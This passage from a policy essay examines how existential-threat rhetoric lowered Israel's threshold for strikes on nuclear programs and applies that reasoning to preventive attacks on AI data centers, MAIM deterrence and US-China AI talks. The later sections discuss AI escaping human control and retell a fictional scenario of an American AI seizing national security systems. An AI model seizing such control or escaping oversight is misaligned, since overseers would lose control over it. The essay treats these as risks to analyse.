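Israeli leaders have also overruled or sidelined their generals on issues other than nuclear strikes. Makovsky and Holt-Ivry recall that Yitzhak Rabin hid the Oslo negotiations from the army because he expected it to object. In 2005 Ariel Sharon's government declined to extend the term of a chief of staff who opposed withdrawing from Gaza. An official who loses an argument or a job over Iran may therefore have lost it for ordinary political reasons.

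Officials probably dissented less in 2025 because they agreed with attacking Iran, although years of pressure on dissenters could also have discouraged them. Ziv (2025), in *The War Within*, describes how security appointments became politicized after Netanyahu returned to office in 2022, and how his government dismissed warnings about its plans for the courts. But Ziv also describes sharp disagreements between Netanyahu and the security chiefs over the war in Gaza, which suggests that they would have objected to the attack on Iran if they had opposed it.

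The 2015 nuclear agreement is the best example of a compromise that came to look like appeasement. Netanyahu likened accepting it to the mistakes of the 1930s, although it required Iran to give up most of its enriched uranium. Shalom (2024) reviews a book that says Netanyahu's speech to Congress failed to win over the American public or most Democratic legislators. Shalom faults the book for leaving out Netanyahu's supporters, who start from the claim that the threat was existential. Their argument can justify damaging relations with a president if doing so has a fair chance of stopping the agreement, but it cannot justify a speech that made the agreement harder to stop.

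Begin did the opposite in August 1982, when he let the PLO's fighters leave Beirut within weeks of comparing the city to Hitler's Berlin.

It is harder to show that other issues came to look trivial. *Securitization climax* places the peak of Netanyahu's warnings in 2012, but *Comparing Israel's 2009 and 2013 Elections* finds that the campaign for the January 2013 election had moved away from security toward social and economic questions. Voters could believe the warnings and still care more about the cost of living. The most open attempt to make other issues look trivial was a post Netanyahu shared in October 2026, but its effect is unknown.

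Begin took Saddam's intentions for granted in 1981, whatever France promised. Fuhrmann offers a more general explanation, that rivals with a history of conflict come to assume the worst of each other. He writes that at the height of the Cold War, American officials were suspicious of nearly everything Moscow did, including policies that were probably harmless. Israel might have distrusted the inspections at Osirak for the same reason, even if Begin had not lost his family in the Holocaust.

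Olmert, by contrast, called the Syrian reactor an existential threat while trying to open peace talks with Assad, so a leader can use the label without believing that the enemy intends genocide.

### How a larger loss lowers the bar

A short calculation shows why the label matters so much. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if Israel does not strike, r the share of that risk that a strike would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of striking. A strike seems worthwhile if

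p × r × L > C

This is equivalent to comparing (p − q) × L with C, where q is the chance of catastrophe after a strike, because p × r equals p − q. Dividing by r × L gives the threshold probability:

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose a strike costs 1 unit (C = 1) and would halve the risk (r = 0.5). If the catastrophe would be a terrible but survivable war, with a loss of 100, the threshold is 2%. If it would be the end of the state, with a loss of 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000. The threshold falls because the speaker has described a larger loss, even if the enemy has become no stronger or more hostile.

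A low threshold for force can be reasonable. If a nuclear attack would end the state, ministers should act on a smaller chance of one than they would for a border war. But no intelligence agency can tell a chance of 0.02% from one of 0.2%, or show that either estimate is too high. Once ministers accept that the loss, L, is enormous and that a strike would work, estimates of the enemy's intentions can hardly change the decision.

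Most opponents of a strike doubted how much it would reduce the risk (r). According to Makovsky and Holt-Ivry, Begin's critics feared before the Osirak raid that, besides bringing condemnation abroad and a possible attack on Dimona, it would not stop Saddam's nuclear effort, would justify Iraq's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would unite the Arab and Muslim world behind rebuilding the program. Moshe Nissim, the minister who wrote about the debates, recalled that the danger of a second Holocaust "tipped the scales for Menachem Begin". That reason concerned the size of the possible loss (L) and did not address the critics' doubts about r.

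The same thing happened over Iran. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Yuval Diskin, former director of Shin Bet*, Diskin objects to Netanyahu and Barak's public claim that acting would end Iran's nuclear program. He does not deny their other claim, that Iran might get a bomb if Israel failed to act.

### When a strike makes the danger worse

A greater loss, L, strengthens the case for a strike only if r is positive. If a strike makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run, as Diskin feared a strike on Iran would, r is negative and a larger L counts against striking.

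Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4%, and bombing would raise it to 6% because the enemy would rebuild in secret with more determination. Then r is −0.5. If catastrophe means a loss of 100, the strike raises the expected loss from 4 to 6, plus a loss of 1 from the strike itself. If it means a loss of 10,000, the strike raises the expected loss from catastrophe from 400 to 600. Someone who believes the state's survival is at stake therefore has the most reason to ask whether a strike would backfire. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about how Saddam reacted to the Osirak raid, backfiring was a real possibility in 1981.

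Ministers usually cannot be sure whether a strike would lower the risk (a positive r) or raise it (a negative r). Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that it would halve the risk and a 30% chance that it would double it. The average r is then 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the strike were certain to halve the risk. This doubt raises the threshold tenfold, from 2% to 20% for a loss of 100 and from 0.02% to 0.2% for a loss of 10,000.

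A strike should also be compared with the alternatives, which leaders avoid doing when they treat every agreement as another Munich. If an agreement would remove 40% of the risk with few downsides, a strike that removes 50% should get credit only for the additional 10 percentage points. If the agreement would remove 60%, the strike is the worse choice however large the possible loss. When that loss is enormous, the downsides of the two policies hardly matter, and the decision depends on which one removes more of the danger.

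The formula also fits the change between 2012 and 2025. The weakening of Hezbollah lowered C, and the hope that American bombers would reach Fordow raised r. With L unchanged, halving C and doubling r would cut the threshold to a quarter of its earlier level. Israel Hayom's *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025) reports that the army discarded plans developed over many years in favor of a sudden blow modeled on its campaign against Hezbollah's leaders. If commanders thought the new plan more likely to work, the threshold would have been lower still.

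### The one-percent doctrine

After the attacks of September 2001, Dick Cheney, by then the American vice president, proposed a rule for such cases while officials were briefing him on possible contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda. If there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response." *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the remark from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

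Cheney's rule is right that it can make sense to act on a 1% chance. If a strike would halve a 1% risk of a loss of 200, a government should accept a loss of up to 1 to carry it out, and a nuclear explosion in a city could easily be 200 times as bad as a small military operation. But the rule is wrong to treat 1% as a certainty. That puts 1 in place of 0.01 in the formula, so the government would accept a loss of up to 100 for the same strike. Reasoning that might justify a raid on a laboratory would then seem to justify a war.

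Cheney's rule also leaves out r. He said the issue was "our response", not the analysis or the weight of the evidence, and Suskind objects in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* that this separated analysis from action. But a government needs analysis to know both whether the threat is real and whether its response would work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism*, warns that precaution in national security can create an "unduly narrow view screen", on which people see only some of the risks. Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* likewise argues that no decision about security can deal with one risk alone. An attack on a nuclear program carries its own small chances of disaster. If every 1% chance counts as a certainty, so must a 1% chance that the attack will start a much larger war.

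No government could follow Cheney's rule consistently, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as certain. Bush's refusal to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 is one example. Begin's premise in 1981 resembles Cheney's rule in that both treat a small or unknown chance as sufficient reason to act. But Begin also relied on ordinary estimates of the reactor's timetable, and his raid had a single target that the air force had good reason to think it could destroy.

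### What else could explain the strikes

Talk of annihilation may cause a government to attack. Leaders may also use it to justify attacks they chose for other reasons, or they may be describing a danger that would have led any government to attack.

A government does not need a memory of genocide to attack a nuclear program. Iran bombed Osirak in 1980, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power reactor later in the Iran-Iraq War. Fuhrmann also writes that Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike a Pakistani enrichment plant, but India abandoned them at the last minute. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear program.

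In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter them. According to an entry of the same title in FORRT's replication database, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test the explanation on new cases.

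The Israeli strikes fit this pattern without reference to the Holocaust. Iraq and Syria were dictatorships that had fought Israel. Iran fits better in 2025 than in 2012 because, by 2025, it and Israel had fired missiles directly at each other. Fuhrmann argues that a history of bad relations can itself lead a government to see a rival's bomb as an existential threat, and he quotes Begin's "another Holocaust" as an example. On that view, Begin's language expressed a fear that many leaders in his position would have felt.

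But Fuhrmann and Kreps count serious consideration together with actual attacks. Their measure would put Israel's 2012 debate over Iran in the same category as the raid on Osirak, so their result cannot explain why Israel bombed one program and not the other. Counting the two together may also be why they found so little effect from fear of the consequences. Fuhrmann's own examples include an Indian government that held back partly because it expected condemnation, and American governments that thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Such fears may stop leaders from carrying out an attack without stopping them from considering one.

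In *All Options on the Table*, Rachel Whitlark puts more weight on individual leaders, arguing that a president's or prime minister's beliefs about nuclear weapons explain when preventive force becomes the preferred policy. She looks for these beliefs in what leaders said before taking office, such as a speech by Bill Clinton on weapons of mass destruction (The Page 99 Test, 2022). This avoids the problem with Begin's press conference, because a belief already on record cannot have been made up later to excuse a decision.

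Whitlark's best-known comparison is between Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, who faced the same Chinese nuclear program. In her account, which Volpe (2018) explains in *Article Review 91*, Kennedy thought the spread of nuclear weapons disastrous and doubted that China could be deterred, so he examined military options. Johnson worried less and let China test its bomb. In Whitlark's theory, a leader declines to consider force only if he is not very worried about the spread of nuclear weapons in general and also thinks the adversary can be deterred. Netanyahu's claim that Iran's leaders belonged to an apocalyptic cult was an argument about whether Iran could be deterred.

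Volpe finds the theory persuasive but incomplete. Johnson may simply have read the studies Kennedy ordered and decided it was too late to act. Very few American leaders have been relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons, so their optimism can hardly be the main reason that attacks are rare. The administration of George H. W. Bush refused even to discuss force against North Korea for fear of spoiling its diplomacy, although it included well-known pessimists such as Cheney. Whitlark also classifies George W. Bush as a president who did not consider force against Syria, which is hard to reconcile with Bush's memoir. Fuhrmann quotes the memoir as saying that "the bombing mission would be straightforward" but would cause severe political damage.

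Whitlark's approach nevertheless suggests how Holocaust memory could influence a decision without speeches about it. The murder of Begin's family may have shaped his beliefs about enemies and foreign promises long before he heard of Osirak. The evidence for that influence is better than the evidence that his language persuaded his colleagues. Ezer Weizman said that "Begin could talk the cabinet into any decision he wanted", but Makovsky and Holt-Ivry write that Begin delayed the raid by nearly eight months, largely to win over Yadin, who was threatening to leave the cabinet. According to Eitan, Begin won him over by sending him large numbers of intelligence reports.

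A leader's beliefs cannot explain the timing, though, since Netanyahu believed much the same things about Iran in 2012 as in 2025.

The timing often suggests that leaders used this language to justify the strikes, since Begin in 1981 and Netanyahu in 2026 invoked the Holocaust mostly after the bombing. But a leader can justify a decision with the same belief that led him to make it, so speeches made afterward do not prove insincerity.

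The Holocaust language used about Lebanon is the hardest to explain as an accurate report of danger, because Begin himself later acknowledged that the PLO did not threaten Israel's existence. If such language ever helped cause a war, it was probably this one, since Begin spoke of Treblinka before the ministers voted. But the ministers thought they were approving a two-day operation, and their votes do not show how large a war they would have accepted to prevent another Treblinka.

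## Whether calling AI an existential threat could have similar effects

Some people who call artificial intelligence an existential threat fear that an AI system will escape human control and kill everyone, including the people who built it. Others fear that a hostile government will use a very powerful AI to subdue their country.

Israeli leaders described Osirak, al-Kibar and Natanz in terms much closer to the fear of a rival's AI than to the fear of AI that escapes control. When the feared danger is a rival's AI, it comes from an enemy gaining a capability it does not yet have, so destroying the enemy's program in time looks like a solution. But if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) would be uncontrollable whoever built it, a government has as much reason to stop its own laboratories as a rival's. Israel did not face this problem with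 nuclear weapons, because nobody expected its own bombs to act against it.

The AI Safety Newsletter argues that a state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and every country's security if it lost control. Because rivals would be in danger either way, the newsletter predicts that they would threaten sabotage or carry it out.

An argument that joined Begin's reasoning to the claim that AI is an existential threat would be harder for a country to answer than Begin's alone. The Begin Doctrine applied to countries that called for Israel's destruction, so a country could in principle escape it by becoming less hostile. Under the joined argument, even a friendly government's AI project would be dangerous, because good intentions do not prevent accidents.

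*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in an American military journal, describes an imagined war between AI systems. On 27 May 2030, an American AI takes total control of US national security systems. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AI puts the threat at nearly 100% and attacks, and the two systems destroy almost all advanced technology. This fictional scenario illustrates how little an enemy's intentions matter once people treat a capability as a threat to survival.

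### Who has proposed force, and on what conditions

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had warned about superintelligence for two decades. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) asked governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful AI, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and make agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

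Yudkowsky's main condition is that the attackers obey the ban themselves. He told readers not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests. Under the Begin Doctrine, by contrast, Israel denied its enemies a weapon it had already built itself. A government that never signed the ban might still see the bombing of its data center as an ordinary act of war.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his plan could cause. He answered that he had meant conventional strikes and had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. But he did not want a nuclear-armed country to think it could protect a data center by threatening to retaliate, so he still accepted some risk of nuclear war.

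In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. If a data center defied the ban and diplomacy failed, they would have the countries that joined the ban destroy it, even under threat of nuclear retaliation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage, ranging from covert operations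 that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. To keep the system stable, they want governments to announce how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The paper partly predicts what frightened governments would do and partly advises on how to live with it. The prediction could help make itself come true, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to prepare sabotage of its own.

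Cold War deterrence relied on a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would probably have been obvious. Under MAIM, a state would attack because a rival was making too much progress, and someone would have to judge how much was too much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that states would probably threaten to "preemptively sabotage" projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. The original paper had called the sabotage "preventive", which is more accurate because preemption responds to an imminent attack, and the rival would not yet have a superintelligence to attack with. Israeli governments have also blurred the distinction between the two words.

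Critics have questioned both the forecast and the advice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims and examines the grounds for them. The claims should be kept separate partly because a government can believe in a threat and still refuse to attack, as George W. Bush did over Syria's reactor in 2007. Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND finds MAIM compelling but rejects threats of preventive war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience" instead.

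Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In their view, the race to develop it becomes most dangerous when governments expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that could withstand a rival's early lead would have less reason to attack. Karl Mueller is the political scientist who studied the cabinet debate over Osirak.

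### Research on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made a more systematic estimate for RAND. They considered how large a shift in power leaders would expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders would see conflict with the rival as inevitable anyway. These factors closely match the terms of the threshold calculation. Burdette and Demelash applied them to three scenarios and concluded that war is improbable.

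They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it first. The Israeli strikes fit this finding. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Osirak and al-Kibar, and it was trying to keep its enemies from getting them. In a race for AGI, the government in Israel's position might therefore be the leader, and its citizens might hear that they would face an existential threat if a weaker country caught up. American companies currently lead Chinese ones by some months.

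The risk of war also depends on what leaders believe, even if those beliefs are false. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes RAND's finding that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". The risk is higher still if they expect change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language page that summarizes another RAND paper, explains that uncertainty about AGI may strengthen the pressure on leaders to act early or discourage them from taking risks. Israeli officials responded in both ways to uncertainty about Iraq's nuclear progress. Begin acted on the shortest estimate, while Yehoshua Saguy thought a longer estimate justified waiting.

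In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work out at what point and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Stokes considers sabotage and strikes on data centers, including strikes before China has AGI. He wants officials to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such an attack and how likely it would be to start a general war.

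*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report's claim that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking Chinese data centers because of what China might later do with them would be "the height of recklessness".

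In the CNAS report, Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. He does not claim that the first country to build AGI would rule the world, and he recommends new diplomatic channels with China. But the report starts from the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists. Officials can use an exercise built on this assumption to choose a response, but not to judge whether the danger is likely enough to need one.

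### How officials react in exercises

In exercises run by RAND, participants work out what to recommend to the president during an AI crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser leading the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one about competing efforts to build AGI. Participants who saw a large advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedure, much as successful securitization does.

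RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, even though the damage was the same in each case. If officials in a real crisis blamed China for what an uncontrolled system had done, fear of rogue AI could lead to a conflict between states.

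The exercises were not controlled experiments, and people who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage may also be more willing to use force for other reasons. The participants knew nobody would die if they were wrong. Neither these exercises nor Burdette and Demelash's scenarios measure how much a warning about AI increases support for an attack.

An experiment modeled on the Israeli studies could test whether calling AI an existential threat has similar effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to read that AI might escape everyone's control, that China might use AI to defeat their country, or something neutral. Participants would then rate their support for a treaty, a cyberattack and an air strike. Asking about support for "strong action" would not be enough, because participants could take that to mean either regulation or bombing. The sample would also have to be much larger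 than in the early Holocaust studies.

### How far the Israeli comparison holds

Israel faced specific enemies who had declared their intentions. Saddam spoke of an Arab atomic weapon, and Ahmadinejad said that Israel should vanish. China and the United States are rivals and could fight over Taiwan, but neither has announced that it will use AI to destroy the other. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley. An American official who inferred a plan for conquest from China's data centers would have less evidence of China's intent than Begin had of Iraq's.

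People who fear losing control of AI often argue that a system could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, without hating anyone. They would trust its statements of good intent no more than Begin trusted a hostile government's promises. But they would have the same reason to distrust an American system as a Chinese one.

No AI disaster has shaped a nation's memory as the Holocaust shaped Israel's. People who want to convey the danger borrow from nuclear history instead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In research on collective victimhood, exclusive memories of suffering were associated with more hawkish views than inclusive ones. Fear of a rival's AI resembles the exclusive kind, and fear of AI that kills everyone resembles the inclusive kind. This is some reason to expect the two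 fears to have different political effects. However, the studies concern past suffering, and people may respond differently to a danger nobody has experienced.

After 7 October, Israelis gave more weight to worst-case arguments, although they had learned little new about Iran's nuclear plans. A first AI accident that killed thousands of people might similarly make later warnings more persuasive, and quickly, even if it involved a different kind of system from the ones in those warnings.

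The data centers used to train the largest AI models are easier to find than to eliminate. They fill whole buildings with specialized chips and use a great deal of electricity. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the new "digital megacampuses" to become high-value military targets. On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial data center, in Bahrain, was struck, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). Iran was retaliating for an attack, not trying to prevent superintelligence. The strikes show that relatively cheap weapons can reach such buildings, but they provide little evidence about whether bombing could stop a national AI program.

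Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, writes in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Osirak was one building that Iraq could not easily replace. A country that lost a data center could move the work to another, and bombing the computers would not eliminate a trained model that had already been copied elsewhere.

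Because a model can be copied, an attacker would also face a deadline. Destroying one site might stop a training run, but after the run ends, the finished model could be anywhere. Begin similarly argued that Israel had to strike Osirak before it started up. But everyone knew roughly when the fuel for Osirak would arrive, while CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor something outsiders can observe. A leader could therefore claim almost every year that this was the last chance to act, and nobody could disprove it.

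This uncertainty also makes it hard to agree on a limit. In their essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues warn about the ambiguous period before AGI arrives and find that traditional arms control fits the technology badly. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and compare the amount with Netanyahu's 2012 red line. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but the amount needed to reach a given ability falls as methods improve, so a fixed limit would become less protective over time.

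The largest difference from the Israeli cases is that China has nuclear weapons, and none of the countries whose nuclear programs Israel attacked could retaliate with them. The closer precedent is the Kennedy administration's discussion of attacking China's nuclear program before its first test. The Johnson administration let the test go ahead, and since then an attacker has had to consider nuclear retaliation.

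### The bar for force against a nuclear power

The threshold probability is C / (r × L), where C is the cost of a strike, r the share of the risk it removes and L the possible loss. Against a nuclear power, C includes the danger of nuclear war. Let w be the chance that the strike causes such a war and W the loss if it does. If w × W is much larger than the other costs, the threshold is approximately

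p = (w × W) / (r × L)

Suppose that bombing data centers would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but bring a 5% chance of nuclear war. If the catastrophe and the war would be equally terrible, bombing would reduce the expected harm only if the chance of an AI catastrophe were otherwise above 10%. Calling the danger existential does little to lower that threshold in this case, because the retaliation could be existential too.

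The result changes if the two losses differ. Someone who thinks AI would kill everyone, but that many people would survive a nuclear war, might consider the AI catastrophe ten times worse, which would lower the threshold to 1%. It could be much lower for someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Yudkowsky can therefore accept some risk of nuclear war without being indifferent to it.

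Fears about a rival's AI often concern a smaller loss. If China merely became richer and more influential, and that were a fiftieth as bad as nuclear war, the formula would give a threshold of 500%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the strike would never be worthwhile. Only a claim that China would conquer or destroy the United States could lower the threshold enough that an attack might make sense.

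Combining fear of extinction with fear of a rival is dangerous because it gives people both an enormous loss to prevent and someone to attack. A speaker who says that AI may wipe out humanity and then that China must not win can make a strike on China seem justified without showing that Chinese AI is more likely than American AI to escape control.

A cyberattack could seem worthwhile at a much lower level of risk than bombing. Suppose it would remove only a tenth of the risk but had a 0.1% chance of causing nuclear war. If the losses on both sides of the comparison were equal, the attack would be worthwhile once the risk exceeded 1%, compared with 10% for the air strike. Talk of survival is therefore more likely to lead first to sabotage, like the cyberattack Israel and the United States reportedly used against the centrifuges at Natanz. The 0.1% estimate depends on the victim believing that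 the attack will stop there, and a government that had read about MAIM's escalation ladder might expect bombing to follow.

An attack can also make an AI disaster more likely. If two countries each have a 5% chance of losing control of their AI systems, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.8%. Suppose the first country sabotages the second's project and halves its risk to 2.5%. Expecting retaliation, the first country then rushes its own work, which raises its risk to 8%. The combined chance is now about 10.3%, slightly higher than before the sabotage.

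A strategist who thinks only about a rival's AI would miss this effect, because they would not count the attacker's own project as a danger. A government worried about uncontrolled AI has to include its own laboratories in its calculations, whereas Israel could leave its own arsenal out when considering Osirak.

An attack on an AI project could backfire and, as with the Israeli strikes, the larger the possible loss, the worse that would be. Anyone considering such an attack would have to ask whether the remaining developers would work more secretly, cut back on safety tests and stop talking to each other.

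### When a shared danger supports restraint

Fear of a common catastrophe can also give rivals a reason to stop racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models their choices using game theory and finds that existential risks such as loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

To see why, take a simplified case in which winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and neither side racing is worth 0. Any attempt to build the AI has a probability e of causing a disaster worth −100 to each country. If its rival stops, a country that continues has an expected payoff of 10(1 − e) − 100e, or 10 − 110e, which is negative when e exceeds about 9%. Above that level, each government would rather stop if the other does too.

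Stopping is still a mistake if the rival keeps racing. A country racing against an equal is as likely to win as to lose, so its expected payoff is 0, leaving aside the disaster. If it stops alone, it is certain to lose if the AI works. Each side therefore needs proof that the other has stopped. In this example, a belief in shared danger makes an agreement possible, but someone still has to design inspections that both countries trust.

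This is close to Yudkowsky's original proposal, without the bombing. When both sides can cause the same disaster, its size becomes a reason to negotiate. Netanyahu argued the reverse to Congress in 2015, saying that the danger from Iran was too great to accept the agreement on offer.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to speak this way, though not consistently. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first formal AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China said in its account of that month's talks that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Analysts interviewed for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi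 summit?* (ABC News, 2026) agreed that the risk was shared but thought competition might get in the way.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

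The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit how powerful a system either country may build.

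Xi had also called for human control of AI in September, as Stan reported. He made both statements in talks with Trump, so they are evidence of what Beijing wants Washington to hear, but they do not show that Beijing would stop a Chinese project or admit American inspectors.

### Why great powers often fail to act together

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments do so little about dangers to humanity. He used the term "macrosecuritization" for attempts to present something as an existential threat to all of humanity rather than to one nation. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he found that the success of these attempts depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world authority can speak for humanity and take the necessary measures, so a few rival governments jointly decide whether to act.

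Sears's theory explains why a warning may be widely believed and still fail. Each great power can accept that AI endangers everyone while fearing that restraint would leave it weaker than its rival. It then has a reason to reinterpret the shared threat as a national one, the danger that its rival will develop advanced AI first. The November talks could be an early step toward agreement, but the new chip controls show that competition continued alongside them.

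The historical record is discouraging. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Their standard for success is high, since governments have signed treaties on both that probably reduced the danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how the atomic bomb became entrenched. In its account, relying on nuclear weapons will eventually lead to catastrophe, but governments believe the weapons bring benefits in the meantime. AI companies and armies could become dependent on AI for similar reasons, well before anyone knows whether its most powerful forms can be controlled.

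Sears wanted governments to organize security policy around human survival, and in *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a framework for dangers of human origin that could cause the collapse of civilization or human extinction. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) writes that this aim differs from national security, though the two often overlap, and requires better relations between the great powers. Under such a policy, damaging a rival's AI project would count as progress only if it lowered the danger to everyone.

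Speaking for humanity has its own risks. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's idea would safeguard humanity or globalize power. A government claiming to protect everyone could demand the right to inspect any laboratory or bomb any data center, and dismiss objections as selfish. When Begin claimed to protect the Jewish people, he at least identified whose safety he meant. If the United States bombed a data center in humanity's name, most people would have had no say in the decision.

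### The cost of keeping quiet

One response would be to avoid the words "existential threat." Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says experts must choose between telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, which could make a preventive attack more likely, and saying little in the hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. He notes that most people would call it crazy to withhold such information from policymakers, but he does not think this settles the question.

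If the danger is real, governments need to be warned about it before they will accept inspections or limits on their own companies. In the example of the two racing countries, each side prefers to stop only if it believes the chance of disaster is above about 9%. If experts withhold their warnings to avoid frightening a leader, he may think the chance is 1% and keep racing, even if the true figure is 20%.

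Staying silent about the dangers of AI might not prevent an attack. Olmert said nothing publicly about the Syrian reactor before he ordered its bombing. Officials also learn about AI from their own intelligence agencies and from companies that sell AI products. If they first took the danger seriously during a crisis, they would have less time to examine it and might hear mainly from people who already favored force.

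Vague or exaggerated warnings also do harm. Israeli officials repeatedly gave dates by which Iran would have a bomb, and the dates passed, which made later warnings easier to dismiss. AI experts could lose credibility in the same way if they said with every new model that this might be the last chance to act. They can reduce that risk by saying which danger they mean, how likely they think it is and what evidence would change their minds.

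People may misread even a careful warning about AI if they want to hear something else. An expert may say that no country can control superintelligence, and an official may conclude only that China must not have it. The expert can make that conclusion less likely by adding that an American system would pose the same danger.
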